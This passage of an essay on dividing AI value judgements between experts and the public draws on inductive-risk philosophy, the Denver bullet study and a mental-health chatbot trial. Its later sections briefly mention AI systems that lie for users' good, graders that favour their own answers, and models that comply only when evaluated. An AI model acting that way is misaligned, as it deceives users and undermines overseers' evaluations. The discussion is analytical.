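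In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement between experts also varied with the question they were asked. Two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.80 on how soothing a response was but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user.

### Rudner: how sure is sure enough?

Experts might disagree even if they had the same evidence and drew the same conclusions from it. The reason is inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. The American philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of the argument:

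1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. A scientist should want much stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe than before passing the buckles. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that level of certainty high enough.

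Rudner thought earlier arguments for values in science were weak. Scientists do choose their topics partly for ethical reasons, and they do have biases, but a critic can answer that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that bias is a failure to do science properly. The decision about when to accept a result is harder to dismiss, because even a scientist who did everything right would have to make it.

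The argument implies that developers who collect yes-or-no ratings can miss agreement between experts. Suppose two psychiatrists are both 96 per cent confident that a claim is true. One marks it "true", and the other, who worries more about a child being harmed if the claim is wrong, marks it "not established". Their ratings suggest that they disagree about the facts, when they differ only in how much they worry about the harm. Something similar may explain part of the disagreement in HealthBench, where physicians could only say whether an answer met a criterion.

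### The threshold

A short calculation shows how sure an expert needs to be. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of passing the claim if it is false, and C2 the cost of blocking it if it is true. Then

expected cost of passing = (1 − p) × C1

expected cost of blocking = p × C2

Passing the claim is better when its expected cost is lower, that is, when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2. Rearranging this gives the rule

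pass the claim if p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold depends only on how bad it is to accept a false claim relative to rejecting a true one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent.

The word "safe" makes "This drug is safe in pregnancy" a mixed claim. Suppose the public has already defined "safe" as causing a named problem in fewer than 1 extra child per 1,000, and experts are 96 per cent confident that the drug meets that definition. If a chatbot passes the claim and it is false, some women will take a drug that harms their children. If the chatbot blocks the claim and it is true, some women will stop taking a drug they need and relapse.

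| Cost of passing a false claim, compared with blocking a true one | Confidence needed | Result at 96 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50.0% | Pass |
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | Pass |
| 24 to 1 | 96.0% | Exactly on the line |
| 50 to 1 | 98.0% | Block |
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | Block |

At 50 to 1, passing the claim has an expected loss of 0.04 × 50 = 2, against 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 for blocking it, so blocking is better. With the same evidence but a ratio of 10 to 1, the expected loss from passing falls to 0.4, so passing is better.

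Institutions already set such thresholds differently. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because they consider convicting the innocent worse.

The formula is a big simplification. It treats every false claim of safety as equally bad, although a drug that harms 2 extra children in 1,000 is much less dangerous than one that harms 200. It also leaves out the option of telling the woman how sure the experts are.

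### Jeffrey: report the probability and stop there

The philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's argument. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should say how probable each one is and leave other people to act on those probabilities.

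His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might use it on children and a vet on pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch is safe could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares it "safe" or "unsafe" cannot be right for both. If the scientist instead reports the probability that it is safe, the doctor and the vet can each weigh that against what is at stake.

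This suits the split well, because experts could report 96 per cent and leave C1 and C2 to the public. It also suits a chatbot, whose developer often doesn't know what a user will do with an answer.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 96 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 96 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the weightiest difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that science textbooks state laws without attaching a degree of confidence to them.

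Rudner's reply matters most near the threshold. A psychiatrist has to stop reading studies at some point and settle on a number, and she may do so sooner if she thinks little is at stake. An estimate two points too low makes no difference at 10 to 1, where 94 and 96 per cent both pass, but it could change the outcome at 50 to 1. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results.

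### Douglas's slides

Jeffrey's proposal removes the value judgement from the end of an investigation. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists make others much earlier, in choices about methods, data and interpretation. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years and kept a fourth group unexposed. They then killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

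Some of the slides were evidently hard to classify. Pathologists who call doubtful tissue cancerous will sometimes be wrong, and enough of these errors make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and lead to needless regulation. If they call it healthy, they will sometimes miss a cancer, which leads to weak regulation. Deciding which mistake to avoid more carefully involves judgments about health and money as well as pathology. Opponents of strict rules used an industry-sponsored review of the slides in the 1990s to weaken water standards in Maine.

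The pathologists have made these choices before anybody calculates a probability from such a study. Douglas considers whether they could instead estimate their uncertainty at each step and carry it through to the final result. That is sometimes impossible. Researchers who study causes of death, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Rudner's reply applies again even where an estimate is possible, because someone has to decide whether the estimate is good enough.

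Douglas thinks values cannot replace evidence. A scientist may demand more evidence for a claim because a mistake would be terrible, but may not believe the claim because she would like it to be true. This distinction is useful to a developer. Douglas accepts the use of values by a psychiatrist who says "I am 96 per cent sure, and that isn't enough for me", but not by one who lowers her estimate because she dislikes drugs in pregnancy.

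### Hedging

Scientists could also avoid value judgements by making weaker claims. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended this strategy, and *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* describes how it works. Scientists can give a range instead of a single figure, state the assumption on which a result depends, or present several readings of ambiguous data. In the dioxin case, they might report how many rats had cancer if all the doubtful slides count as cancer and how many if none do. Betz thinks careful hedging can make a claim about as certain as "Africa is larger than Australia", leaving so little risk of error that nobody has to judge how bad an error would be.

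Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives its authors rules for expressing uncertainty. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to translate its claims, so the value judgements remain.

Hedging also makes a claim less useful. Suppose psychiatrists say only that a drug has between an 85 and 99 per cent chance of being safe. They are very unlikely to be wrong, but their range doesn't settle whether the drug passes, whether the required odds of safety are 10 to 1 or 50 to 1. A developer who wants a decision must pick a number inside the range, and that choice requires the value judgement that the experts avoided.

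*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging for a different reason and in fewer cases. It argues that a scientific claim used to justify a public decision should rest on widely shared standards, so scientists should hedge when the unhedged claim would depend on standards that are not widely shared. This seems a sensible rule for dividing oversight between experts and the public. Experts needn't hedge a result that stays the same under strict and lenient standards, but they should report both results when the choice of standard changes the answer.

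### Letting the public set the ratio

A developer could try to restore the division between experts and the public by asking the public how to weigh the two kinds of error. Citizens would hear what a relapse is like and what the drug might do to a child, then say how many unnecessary warnings they would accept to prevent one false assurance of safety. If they said 50, the threshold would be 98.0 per cent. Experts would supply the probability but would not decide whether 96 per cent is enough.

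This deals well with the value judgement that Rudner identified. It also lets everyone see the ratio and argue about it. But the developer can't use one ratio for everything. As Jeffrey's vaccine example shows, how bad an error is depends on what people do with the claim, so the public might want 50 to 1 for a drug taken in pregnancy and 2 to 1 for a hair-loss treatment.

High ratios also require very precise experts. In 100 confident claims, a group of experts that is right 96 per cent of the time will make about 4 mistakes, and a group that is right 98 per cent of the time will make about 2. Luck could easily produce that difference, so a developer would need a record of many hundreds of claims to tell whether the experts meet the public's threshold.

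Caution may be counted twice if experts build it into their estimates. Suppose a psychiatrist believes that a drug is 99 per cent likely to be safe but writes 96 because she is afraid of being wrong. The developer then applies the public's ratio of 50 to 1 and blocks a claim that should have passed. She should be told in her instructions that the public has already allowed for the harm from mistakes.

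The repair helps least with the choices that Douglas describes. Suppose the evidence on the drug includes doubtful scans of newborns. Counting them as normal makes the experts 99 per cent confident, while counting them as abnormal makes them 96 per cent confident. At the public's ratio of 50 to 1, the drug passes if the scans are counted as normal and fails if they are counted as abnormal, so whoever reads the scans decides the outcome.

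Could the public set a ratio for the scans too? Douglas considers a similar arrangement, in which outside overseers take over the ethical side of research. They would have to follow a project at every stage and have the power to change it, and the scientists would probably resent them. Often only the scientists would know where an error might happen. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which an outsider would not have known to ask about, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was negligibly small.

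Douglas's objection is strong against supervising every choice, but a developer only needs to supervise those that could change the result. The developer can ask experts to repeat the analysis with the doubtful scans counted each way. If the drug passes or fails both times, the choice made no difference. If the result changes, citizens can say which error in reading the scans they would rather risk. The public still depends on experts to notice that a choice matters and to be honest about it.

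### When may non-experts object?

If experts' verdicts contain value judgements, the public may sometimes have good reason to reject them. In *Science, Values, and Citizens*, Douglas (2017) lists four grounds for disputing scientific claims: faith, evidence, the conduct of scientists, and values. She sets faith aside because someone who believes something regardless of the evidence isn't really arguing about science.

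Disputes over evidence are legitimate, but non-experts seldom have better evidence than experts. One exception is British sheep farmers, who once knew more about how their animals grazed than the scientists advising them.

People may also object that scientists have behaved badly or ignored their critics. A journalist, rather than another scientist, exposed Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent research linking a vaccine to autism. Doctors were slow to accept that bacteria can cause ulcers. To raise this kind of objection, people need some understanding of how science ought to work, but not much knowledge of the subject.

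Non-experts may also object for two reasons that involve values. One is that they think scientists have studied the wrong question. Douglas mentions parents who accept that vaccines do not cause autism but want to know what makes a particular child likely to have a rare, serious side effect. Doctors often cannot tell them, because research has concentrated on whether vaccines are safe and effective for the population as a whole.

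People may also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Douglas's example is a dispute over whether certain pesticides harm bees. Someone who cares most about bees may want to restrict the pesticides on fairly weak evidence of harm, while someone who cares most about farmers' crops may want stronger evidence. Douglas thinks it is rational for each of them to trust experts who share their values, because those experts will require as much evidence as they would themselves.

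The advice to trust experts who share one's values suits plain verdicts better than probabilities. A scientist who loves bees may also overestimate the harm to them, as the experiments on moral views and factual beliefs give reason to expect, and a bee-lover who trusts her will pick up the error. When experts report probabilities, a citizen has less need for experts who share her values and can look for those with the best track record instead.

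Under the strong form of the split, the experts' answer stands whatever the public thinks. Douglas's account suggests that only the experts' probability should stand in this way, and only after people have had a chance to challenge the evidence, the conduct of the research and the choice of question. A citizen can say "96 per cent isn't enough" without denying any fact. Douglas holds that values cannot make up for a lack of evidence, so a citizen who says "I don't care what the studies found" cannot use the same defence.

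### When AI knows more than the experts

All of this assumes that experts can judge an AI system's claims, but in some parts of mathematics they no longer have to. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was too long for anyone to read carefully, but Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

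A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means, and decide whether it was worth proving. This matters more outside pure mathematics. Suppose a proof shows that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Someone had to choose that property and that size, and the proof does not rule out other faults. No comparable method exists for proving a drug safe, because safety depends on what happens to patients.

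For predictions, a developer can check results instead of reasoning, using the calibration and forecasting scores that Kazeev and Phan prefer to raters' approval. A common forecasting score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a claim that proves true and 0 for one that proves false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a psychiatrist believes that a claim is 96 per cent likely to be true. If she says so, she can expect a score of

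0.96 × (1 − 0.96)² + 0.04 × (0 − 0.96)² = 0.0384

If she cautiously says 90 per cent instead, her expected score is 0.0420, which is worse. She gets the best expected score by stating what she believes, and the scoring formula doesn't include C1 or C2. The score therefore discourages the double caution that could distort the public's ratio, whether the forecaster is a psychiatrist or an AI system.

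Calibration alone does not make a system useful. One that predicted a 77 per cent chance of a yes for every judgement in HealthBench would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would never distinguish a good answer from a bad one. Forecasts also cannot be scored until their outcomes are known, and a drug's effects on a child may take years to appear. Someone must then classify those effects, as the pathologists had to classify Douglas's slides.

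Kazeev and Phan accept that someone must also choose which outcome to score. Advice about education, for example, could aim at higher earnings, more independence or a more united society. They would let the user's goal decide, and they treat the choice as a legitimate question of values where the goal is in dispute. They also warn that a system trained only on outcomes might learn to lie for people's own good, since patients who have too much faith in a treatment are more likely to stick to it. They would therefore forbid dishonesty even when it improves the result.

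AI systems could also take over the experts' job of grading. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But a grader that matches doctors' yes-or-no verdicts may also have learned their thresholds, including value judgements that dividing oversight would leave to the public. Agreement with doctors also cannot show that a model knows more than they do.

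Language models also often favour their own answers when grading, even over answers that people consider just as good. So if an AI system wrote the supportive answer to the pregnant woman, a developer should be reluctant to let the same system decide whether the answer's claims are true.

Experts would still have work to do if AI systems predicted better than they did. They would check that a formal statement or a definition of relapse captures what people care about, look for doubtful data, and decide whether a system's past successes resemble the case at hand. Suppose an AI system puts the probability that the drug is safe at 99 per cent, the doctors say 96, and the public has set the ratio at 50 to 1. The claim passes only if the developer uses the system's figure. If the system has beaten doctors on thousands of similar predictions about drugs in pregnancy, the developer has a good reason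 to do so. A record on chemistry exams or on drugs for other patients would be a much weaker reason.

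## Combining the two judgements into one decision

Once experts have estimated what each answer will lead to and the public has said how much each result matters, someone still has to decide which answer the chatbot gives. For a single claim about a drug's safety, the public's ratio of 50 to 1 was enough to decide. Most answers affect several things people care about, and may be better for one but worse for another. A developer could give both sets of judgements to a committee, or use a formula that turns them into one score. The best-known trial of such a formula was about police ammunition.

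### The Denver bullet study

In 1974 the police department in Denver, Colorado, decided to change its handgun bullets. It argued that the usual round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", so someone shot with it might still fire back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which supporters said would flatten on impact, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused far worse injuries. The city held hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

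*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how people argued for one bullet or another without separating what a police bullet should achieve from how each bullet behaves. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman, who published their study of the dispute in 1976, thought that policy makers and ballistics experts had each taken on the other's job and were doing it poorly.

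Hammond and Adelman first asked the policy makers what mattered about a bullet, and arrived at three dimensions:

- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders.

Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three dimensions equally and combined the weights with the ratings.

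The ratings showed that a more effective bullet is not necessarily more harmful. Effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depend mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrates. Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that was more effective than the standard one and less likely to injure or to threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

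### Where the weights came from

Hammond and Adelman suggested the equal weights because the policy makers could not agree on any. Two researchers therefore supplied the most disputed value judgement in the study, and policy makers supplied the rest. Neither group was a sample of Denver's residents, some of whom were much more likely than others to be shot at.

The choice of weights mattered less than it might have because, according to Dawes, only eight bullets were in real contention. Each of the others had a rival that was at least as good on both effectiveness and harm, and better on at least one, so any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so preferring it required no weights. Somebody who cared only about police officers and somebody who cared only about bystanders could both support it. Developers will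 not always have an option that is better on every dimension.

Equal weights can also favour a concern that is split into several dimensions. The two harm ratings rose and fell together almost perfectly, so harm had about two-thirds of the total weight and effectiveness one-third. If the policy makers had named a single "harm" dimension, it would have had half. Similarly, if a developer lists a pregnant woman's health, safety and recovery as three objectives and her freedom to choose as one, equal weighting gives her choice a quarter of the weight before anyone votes. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists earlier experiments, including a 1988 study of how splitting objectives affected the weights that 256 business students used to evaluate jobs, and a 2008 study of whether instruction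 could reduce the bias.

A weight also means little unless people know how much the options differ on each dimension. The table compares three imaginary bullets on effectiveness and injury only. In the last column, the worst bullet on each dimension gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Bullet | Stops the person | Causes serious injury | Equal weights on percentages | Equal weights on 0-to-1 scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
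| P | 60% | 50% | 60 − 50 = 10 | 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |
| Q | 50% | 45% | 50 − 45 = 5 | 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75 |
| R | 20% | 48% | 20 − 48 = −28 | 0.00 + 0.40 = 0.40 |

Bullet P wins on percentages and Q wins on the 0-to-1 scales, although both calculations use "equal" weights. On the 0-to-1 scales, cutting injuries by 5 points counts as much as raising effectiveness by 40, which few people would accept if asked. If the police remove bullet R, which nobody wants, from the options, P and Q tie on these scales at 1.00 each. Dawes warns that adding unlike quantities without standardising them is nonsensical, but choosing the scale is partly a value judgement. It is safer to ask people about definite amounts, such as how many points of effectiveness they would give up to prevent one serious injury in every 100 shootings.

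### Why use a formula?

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) summarises the general lessons Adelman drew in 1988 from Denver and similar cases. Adelman divided the judgements behind a policy into value judgements, factual judgements and "evaluative judgments", his term for overall verdicts. In his view, policy makers should be responsible for the values and technical experts for the facts. Researchers can model both numerically and should combine them by an explicit method, and everyone should be able to see what their own judgements imply.

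Adelman's policy makers are not the public, so his division would suit Lippmann, who wanted experts to inform a responsible official, at least as well as it suits the split between experts and the public. Other researchers of that period did ask ordinary people. In a 1990 study, Keeney and colleagues used focus groups and numerical questions to find out what 14 social science teachers and 9 engineers valued in long-term energy policy.

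Hammond still held this idea in 1992. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, which he wrote with Harvey and Hastie, argues that people who don't use explicit methods to deal with scientific uncertainty fail to separate facts from values, which wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes.

One reason to use a formula rather than a committee is that people are inconsistent. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed experiments in which pairs of people who had learned conflicting ways of using the same information had to agree on a series of judgements. Their approaches became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person applied the new approach less consistently. Two committee members with the same priorities might likewise disagree about the pregnant woman's question only because they apply those priorities inconsistently. A formula would always give the same result for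 the same weights and estimates.

Dawes adds evidence that simple formulas can beat experts. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the later diagnosis. An equally weighted sum of the standardised scores had a correlation of 0.34, and the best possible weights gave 0.46. These results support using formulas for predictions, but they do not show that formulas lead to better decisions about values.

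Equal weights do well in such studies because moderate changes in the weights often make little difference. If two qualities are unrelated, a score that counts the first one double and a score that counts the second one double still have a correlation of 0.80. But Dawes says that this holds generally only if the qualities are not negatively related. For two standardised qualities with correlation r, the correlation between those two scores is

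(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

which falls to zero when r is −0.8. Weights therefore matter most when improving one thing usually means giving up another, and that is when a developer most needs to ask the public.

### Konya and colleagues' formula

Konya and colleagues derive a similar formula for AI systems. It keeps the sum that produced the verdicts of Ana, Ben and Carla, the three invented raters, but replaces the raters' own predictions to avoid "normative-empirical conflation".

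Ideally, the developer would ask people how much they want each possible future and use the best available forecasts for the probabilities. Nobody can do this for every future, so Konya and colleagues use a short list of objectives instead. They assume that how much a person wants a future is roughly the sum of the weights she gives to the objectives it achieves. The sum over futures then becomes a sum over objectives, and the developer can replace each rater's predictions with the experts':

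S(a) = w₁ × Δp₁(a) + w₂ × Δp₂(a) + … 

Here S(a) is the score of answer a, w₁ is the public's weight for objective 1, and Δp₁(a) is the experts' estimate of how much the answer changes the chance of achieving that objective, compared with giving no answer. The developer picks the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the public has two objectives for the pregnant woman's question, and gives a weight of 0.7 to protecting her health and 0.3 to respecting her choice. The table applies these weights to two sets of invented estimates.

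| Source of the estimates | Answer | Change in chance that her health is protected | Change in chance that her choice is respected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | See your doctor first | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.140 − 0.015 = 0.125 |
| Experts | Support stopping | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.014 + 0.060 = 0.046 |
| Lay people | See your doctor first | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0.035 − 0.030 = 0.005 |
| Lay people | Support stopping | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.035 + 0.060 = 0.095 |

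With the same weights, the experts' estimates favour the cautious answer and the lay estimates favour the supportive one. The lay people believe that both answers protect her health equally well, so they would prefer the supportive answer if they gave her choice any weight at all. A developer who saw only their verdicts might conclude that the public cares mainly about choice, even though it gives health more than twice as much weight.

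The formula also shows how precisely the developer needs to know the weights. With the experts' estimates, the two answers tie when health has a weight of about 0.53 and choice about 0.47. A survey that put the weight for health between 0.65 and 0.75 would be precise enough.

Women who have faced the decision may have to supply the estimates for respecting her choice, because they know whether "See your doctor first" sounds dismissive.

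### The mental-health trial

Konya and colleagues tested a version of this approach on three types of mental-health request: requests for general information, non-urgent requests for advice, and high-risk requests, such as those from people in imminent danger of harming themselves. They recruited seven mental-health experts and about 600 Americans chosen to match the US population by age, gender and political party.

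The public's task was to settle the normative objectives, meaning the outcomes and constraints that the chatbot's behaviour should serve:

1. **Proposing.** About 300 people learned about the type of request, shared relevant experiences and considered the trade-offs in an online dialogue. They then suggested good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that the chatbot should respect, producing more than 1,000 statements. About ten people voted on each statement, and an algorithm predicted how the others would have voted.
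2. **Summarising.** The researchers kept statements that about half or more of every demographic group seemed to support. GPT-4 turned these into a draft list of objectives.
3. **Rewording.** The experts improved the list in a workshop lasting one to two hours.
4. **Voting.** Another 300 or so people voted on each objective and on the list as a whole, and ranked the objectives by preference. An objective survived if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group.

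Each final list contained five to seven good outcomes, five to seven bad outcomes and five to seven values. One good outcome for high-risk requests was "The user avoids impulsive actions", and one value was compassion. Between 96 and 98 per cent of voters supported each list as a whole. In the least supportive demographic group, between 92 and 96 per cent did.

The experts then worked out rules for achieving the objectives. GPT-4 drafted some from the experts' comments on sample answers, the experts suggested others, and the combined list was cut to between 9 and 27 rules for each type of request. One rule barred the chatbot from promising that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom. Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. A rule's score was the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over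 all the objectives. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and the rules scored between 0.13 and 0.65, with an average of 0.35.

In the last stage, another model, GPT-4o, graded how well a chatbot's answer followed each rule. The researchers averaged those grades into a score, giving more weight to the rules that experts had rated more helpful. To test these automatic scores, experts directly rated how well each of 65 answers served the objectives. The scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.841. The researchers also report an AUC of 0.964, meaning that an answer the experts rated positively would get a higher automatic score than one they rated negatively about 96 per cent of the time.

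The researchers asked experts whether each rule would achieve the objectives and whether they personally supported it. On average, the experts' predictions correlated positively (+0.23) with how useful a rule was for scoring answers, while their personal support correlated slightly negatively (−0.17). This is weak evidence, from a small number of rules, that experts are more useful when they predict than when they say what they like.

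The researchers also had AI models predict whether rules would help. GPT-4's predictions agreed with those of individual experts about as well as a single expert's did, but less well than the combined predictions of several experts. Today's models are much more capable, so they might do better. A developer could replace the human forecasters with AI without reducing the public's role, because the public's objectives would stay the same.

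### Weaknesses of the trial

The correlation of 0.841 shows that the automatic scores could largely reproduce experts' opinions, but not that the answers helped anyone. Experts wrote the rules, judged them and supplied the standard of success, so a mistaken belief they all shared would have made the method look better. A stronger test would track whether users avoided impulsive actions.

The experts' ratings were also partly value judgements. An expert who judged whether an answer showed compassion was applying a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To give one rating for a whole list of objectives, she also had to decide, without any input from the public, how much a lapse in compassion mattered compared with a gain in safety.

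Experts also reworded the public's objectives before the vote. Konya and colleagues included the second dialogue partly to catch any change of meaning. This safeguard is useful, but people voting on a list can only reject what is on it, and they may not notice if an idea from the first dialogue is missing.

The level of public support is impressive but hard to interpret. An earlier project by Konya and others had produced a chatbot policy on mental health that 76 per cent of the US public supported. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher this time because people no longer had to agree about which policy would work. That is plausible, but the people, the wording and the procedure also differed between the two projects, and nobody randomly assigned participants to vote on either policies or objectives.

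Vagueness could also explain much of the difference. Almost everyone wants a user in crisis to avoid impulsive actions, but people may disagree about whether leaving a husband after years of unhappiness is impulsive. One rule matched to that objective forbids the chatbot from offering unsolicited advice such as "You should just break up with your partner." Voters who supported the objective did not necessarily support the rule.

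The sample also under-represented people who are worried about AI. Only 19 per cent of participants were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52 per cent in a 2023 national survey. People who distrust chatbots might have wanted different objectives, such as ending the conversation and passing the user to a human.

### The public's ranking does not count

The most important difference between the formula and the trial is how they weight the objectives. Participants in the trial ranked the objectives, and the researchers gave each one a preference score from 0, if everyone ranked it last, to 1, if everyone ranked it first. But they used these scores only to order the list, and averaged over the objectives equally when scoring rules and answers. They reasoned that nearly everyone supported each objective, so each could have a weight of about 1.

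That confuses how many people want something with how much they want it. Nearly everybody wants a surgeon to be both competent and polite, but few people consider the two equally important. In the antidepressant example, replacing 0.7 and 0.3 with equal weights of 1 changes the result:

See your doctor first: 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

Support stopping: −0.02 + 0.20 = 0.18

The supportive answer now wins, against the priorities that the public stated.

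The formula also requires an estimate of how much an answer changes the chance of success, but in the trial experts said only whether a rule would help or hurt. A rule that every expert expects to help slightly therefore gets the highest possible rating for that objective, above a rule that could prevent many suicides but that one expert doubts.

The researchers tested the effect of one set of weights by treating all the rules as equally helpful. The correlation with experts' ratings fell only slightly, to 0.833. The weights made little difference, as with Dawes's predictions. One would expect this, since the experts considered every rule helpful overall. The objectives were weighted equally throughout.

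A developer could include the ranking in the score by multiplying each objective by its preference score. This would probably be an improvement, but a ranking doesn't show how much more one objective matters than another. A person who ranks survival first and reassurance second might consider survival slightly more important or a thousand times more important. The developer would still have to ask people how much of one they would give up for the other.

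### Who settles conflicts between objectives?

Konya and colleagues looked for objectives that people share, and acknowledge that future work should deal with conflicting ones. Konya has since worked on a setting with much deeper conflict, in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which is about Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. But objectives can conflict even when everyone shares them. For non-urgent requests, the trial's list included making the user feel validated and preventing a clinically inaccurate view of mental health. Suppose a man writes that an online quiz has shown he is bipolar. A rule that tells the chatbot to question his conclusion helps prevent an inaccurate view but makes him feel less validated. If all the experts agree on this, their judgements on the two objectives cancel out in the average, so the score reflects neither effect, even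 though nobody has decided how to resolve the conflict.

If the public chooses the objectives but not their weights, whoever comes next in the process sets the weights in practice, whether that is the expert who drafts the rules, the model that grades the answers or the developer. Coyne's separate pipelines have the same problem, since someone must decide how much each one counts. To leave values to the public, the split must let the public set the weights as well as choose the objectives. Collective Constitutional AI did not let the public set the weights either.

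*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows that people can set weights for a decision as serious as who receives a donor heart. Among the community members studied, the years of life gained from each heart got the highest weight, 0.37, followed by survival for a year on the waiting list. Transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and efficient transport got 0.1 or less. This simple weighted sum predicted people's choices at least as accurately as language models that had also seen their written explanations.

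The community's weights were averages, and the researchers call averaging just one of many possible methods. It can produce a decision that most people oppose. Suppose three citizens give the pregnant woman's health weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.63, above the break-even point of 0.53, so the chatbot gives the cautious answer. But two of the three citizens have weights below 0.53 and would choose the supportive answer. Using the median, 0.5, would follow the majority but ignore how strongly the first citizen feels.

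An average also leaves out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that if one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, a system based on preferences records only a difference in taste. Each group may have an argument that the other has never heard. Kitcher recommends discussion before the vote, which gives people a chance to hear those arguments, but the final number still won't show which ones persuaded them.

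People may also not understand what their weights imply. Hammond and Brehmer built an early computer program that let people in a dispute see their own priorities, compare them with an opponent's and find out the effect of changing them. According to Dhami and Mumpower, such feedback has helped people resolve conflicts faster. A developer could similarly show citizens that a weight of 0.7 leads to the cautious answer and 0.5 to the supportive one. But a citizen who is sure the experts are wrong might then pick whichever weight gives the answer he wants, so his predictions would again influence the result through weights that are meant to express only his values.

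The user could also set some of the weights. The public might decide that health should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.8 and leave the rest to the woman. In this example, her own priorities would determine which answer she gets. This seems attractive when the consequences fall mainly on the user, but harder to justify the more they fall on her child.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

With fixed weights, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another. Suppose a third answer exaggerates the danger of stopping in order to frighten the woman into seeing her doctor. Experts estimate that it would change the chance of protecting her health by +0.35 and of respecting her choice by −0.10. It scores

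0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.215

and beats both honest answers. Konya and colleagues would add a separate term for values that apply to the answer itself, whatever its consequences. If a lie costs 0.1, the frightening answer falls to 0.115 and loses to the honest cautious answer at 0.125. But if it worked slightly better and improved the chance of protecting her health by 0.40, it would score 0.15 and win again. A price on lying is not a ban on lying.

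A developer who wants to ban dishonest answers has to exclude them first and then use the scores to choose the best of the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes rules of conduct in the same way, saying that a model should follow a rule that takes precedence over a user's request, however valuable the task. The paper also points out that a reward model that gives a single score can still learn different trade-offs for different situations, so the objection applies only to fixed weights.

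Even a flexible score may not reliably enforce a ban. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training models by scoring their behaviour tends to select for models that comply when they are being evaluated. It recommends designing systems so that forbidden options are unavailable, and using training and oversight for rules that require interpretation. Some options are easier to remove than others. For example, a developer can deny a chatbot access to a patient's records but cannot remove its ability to exaggerate.

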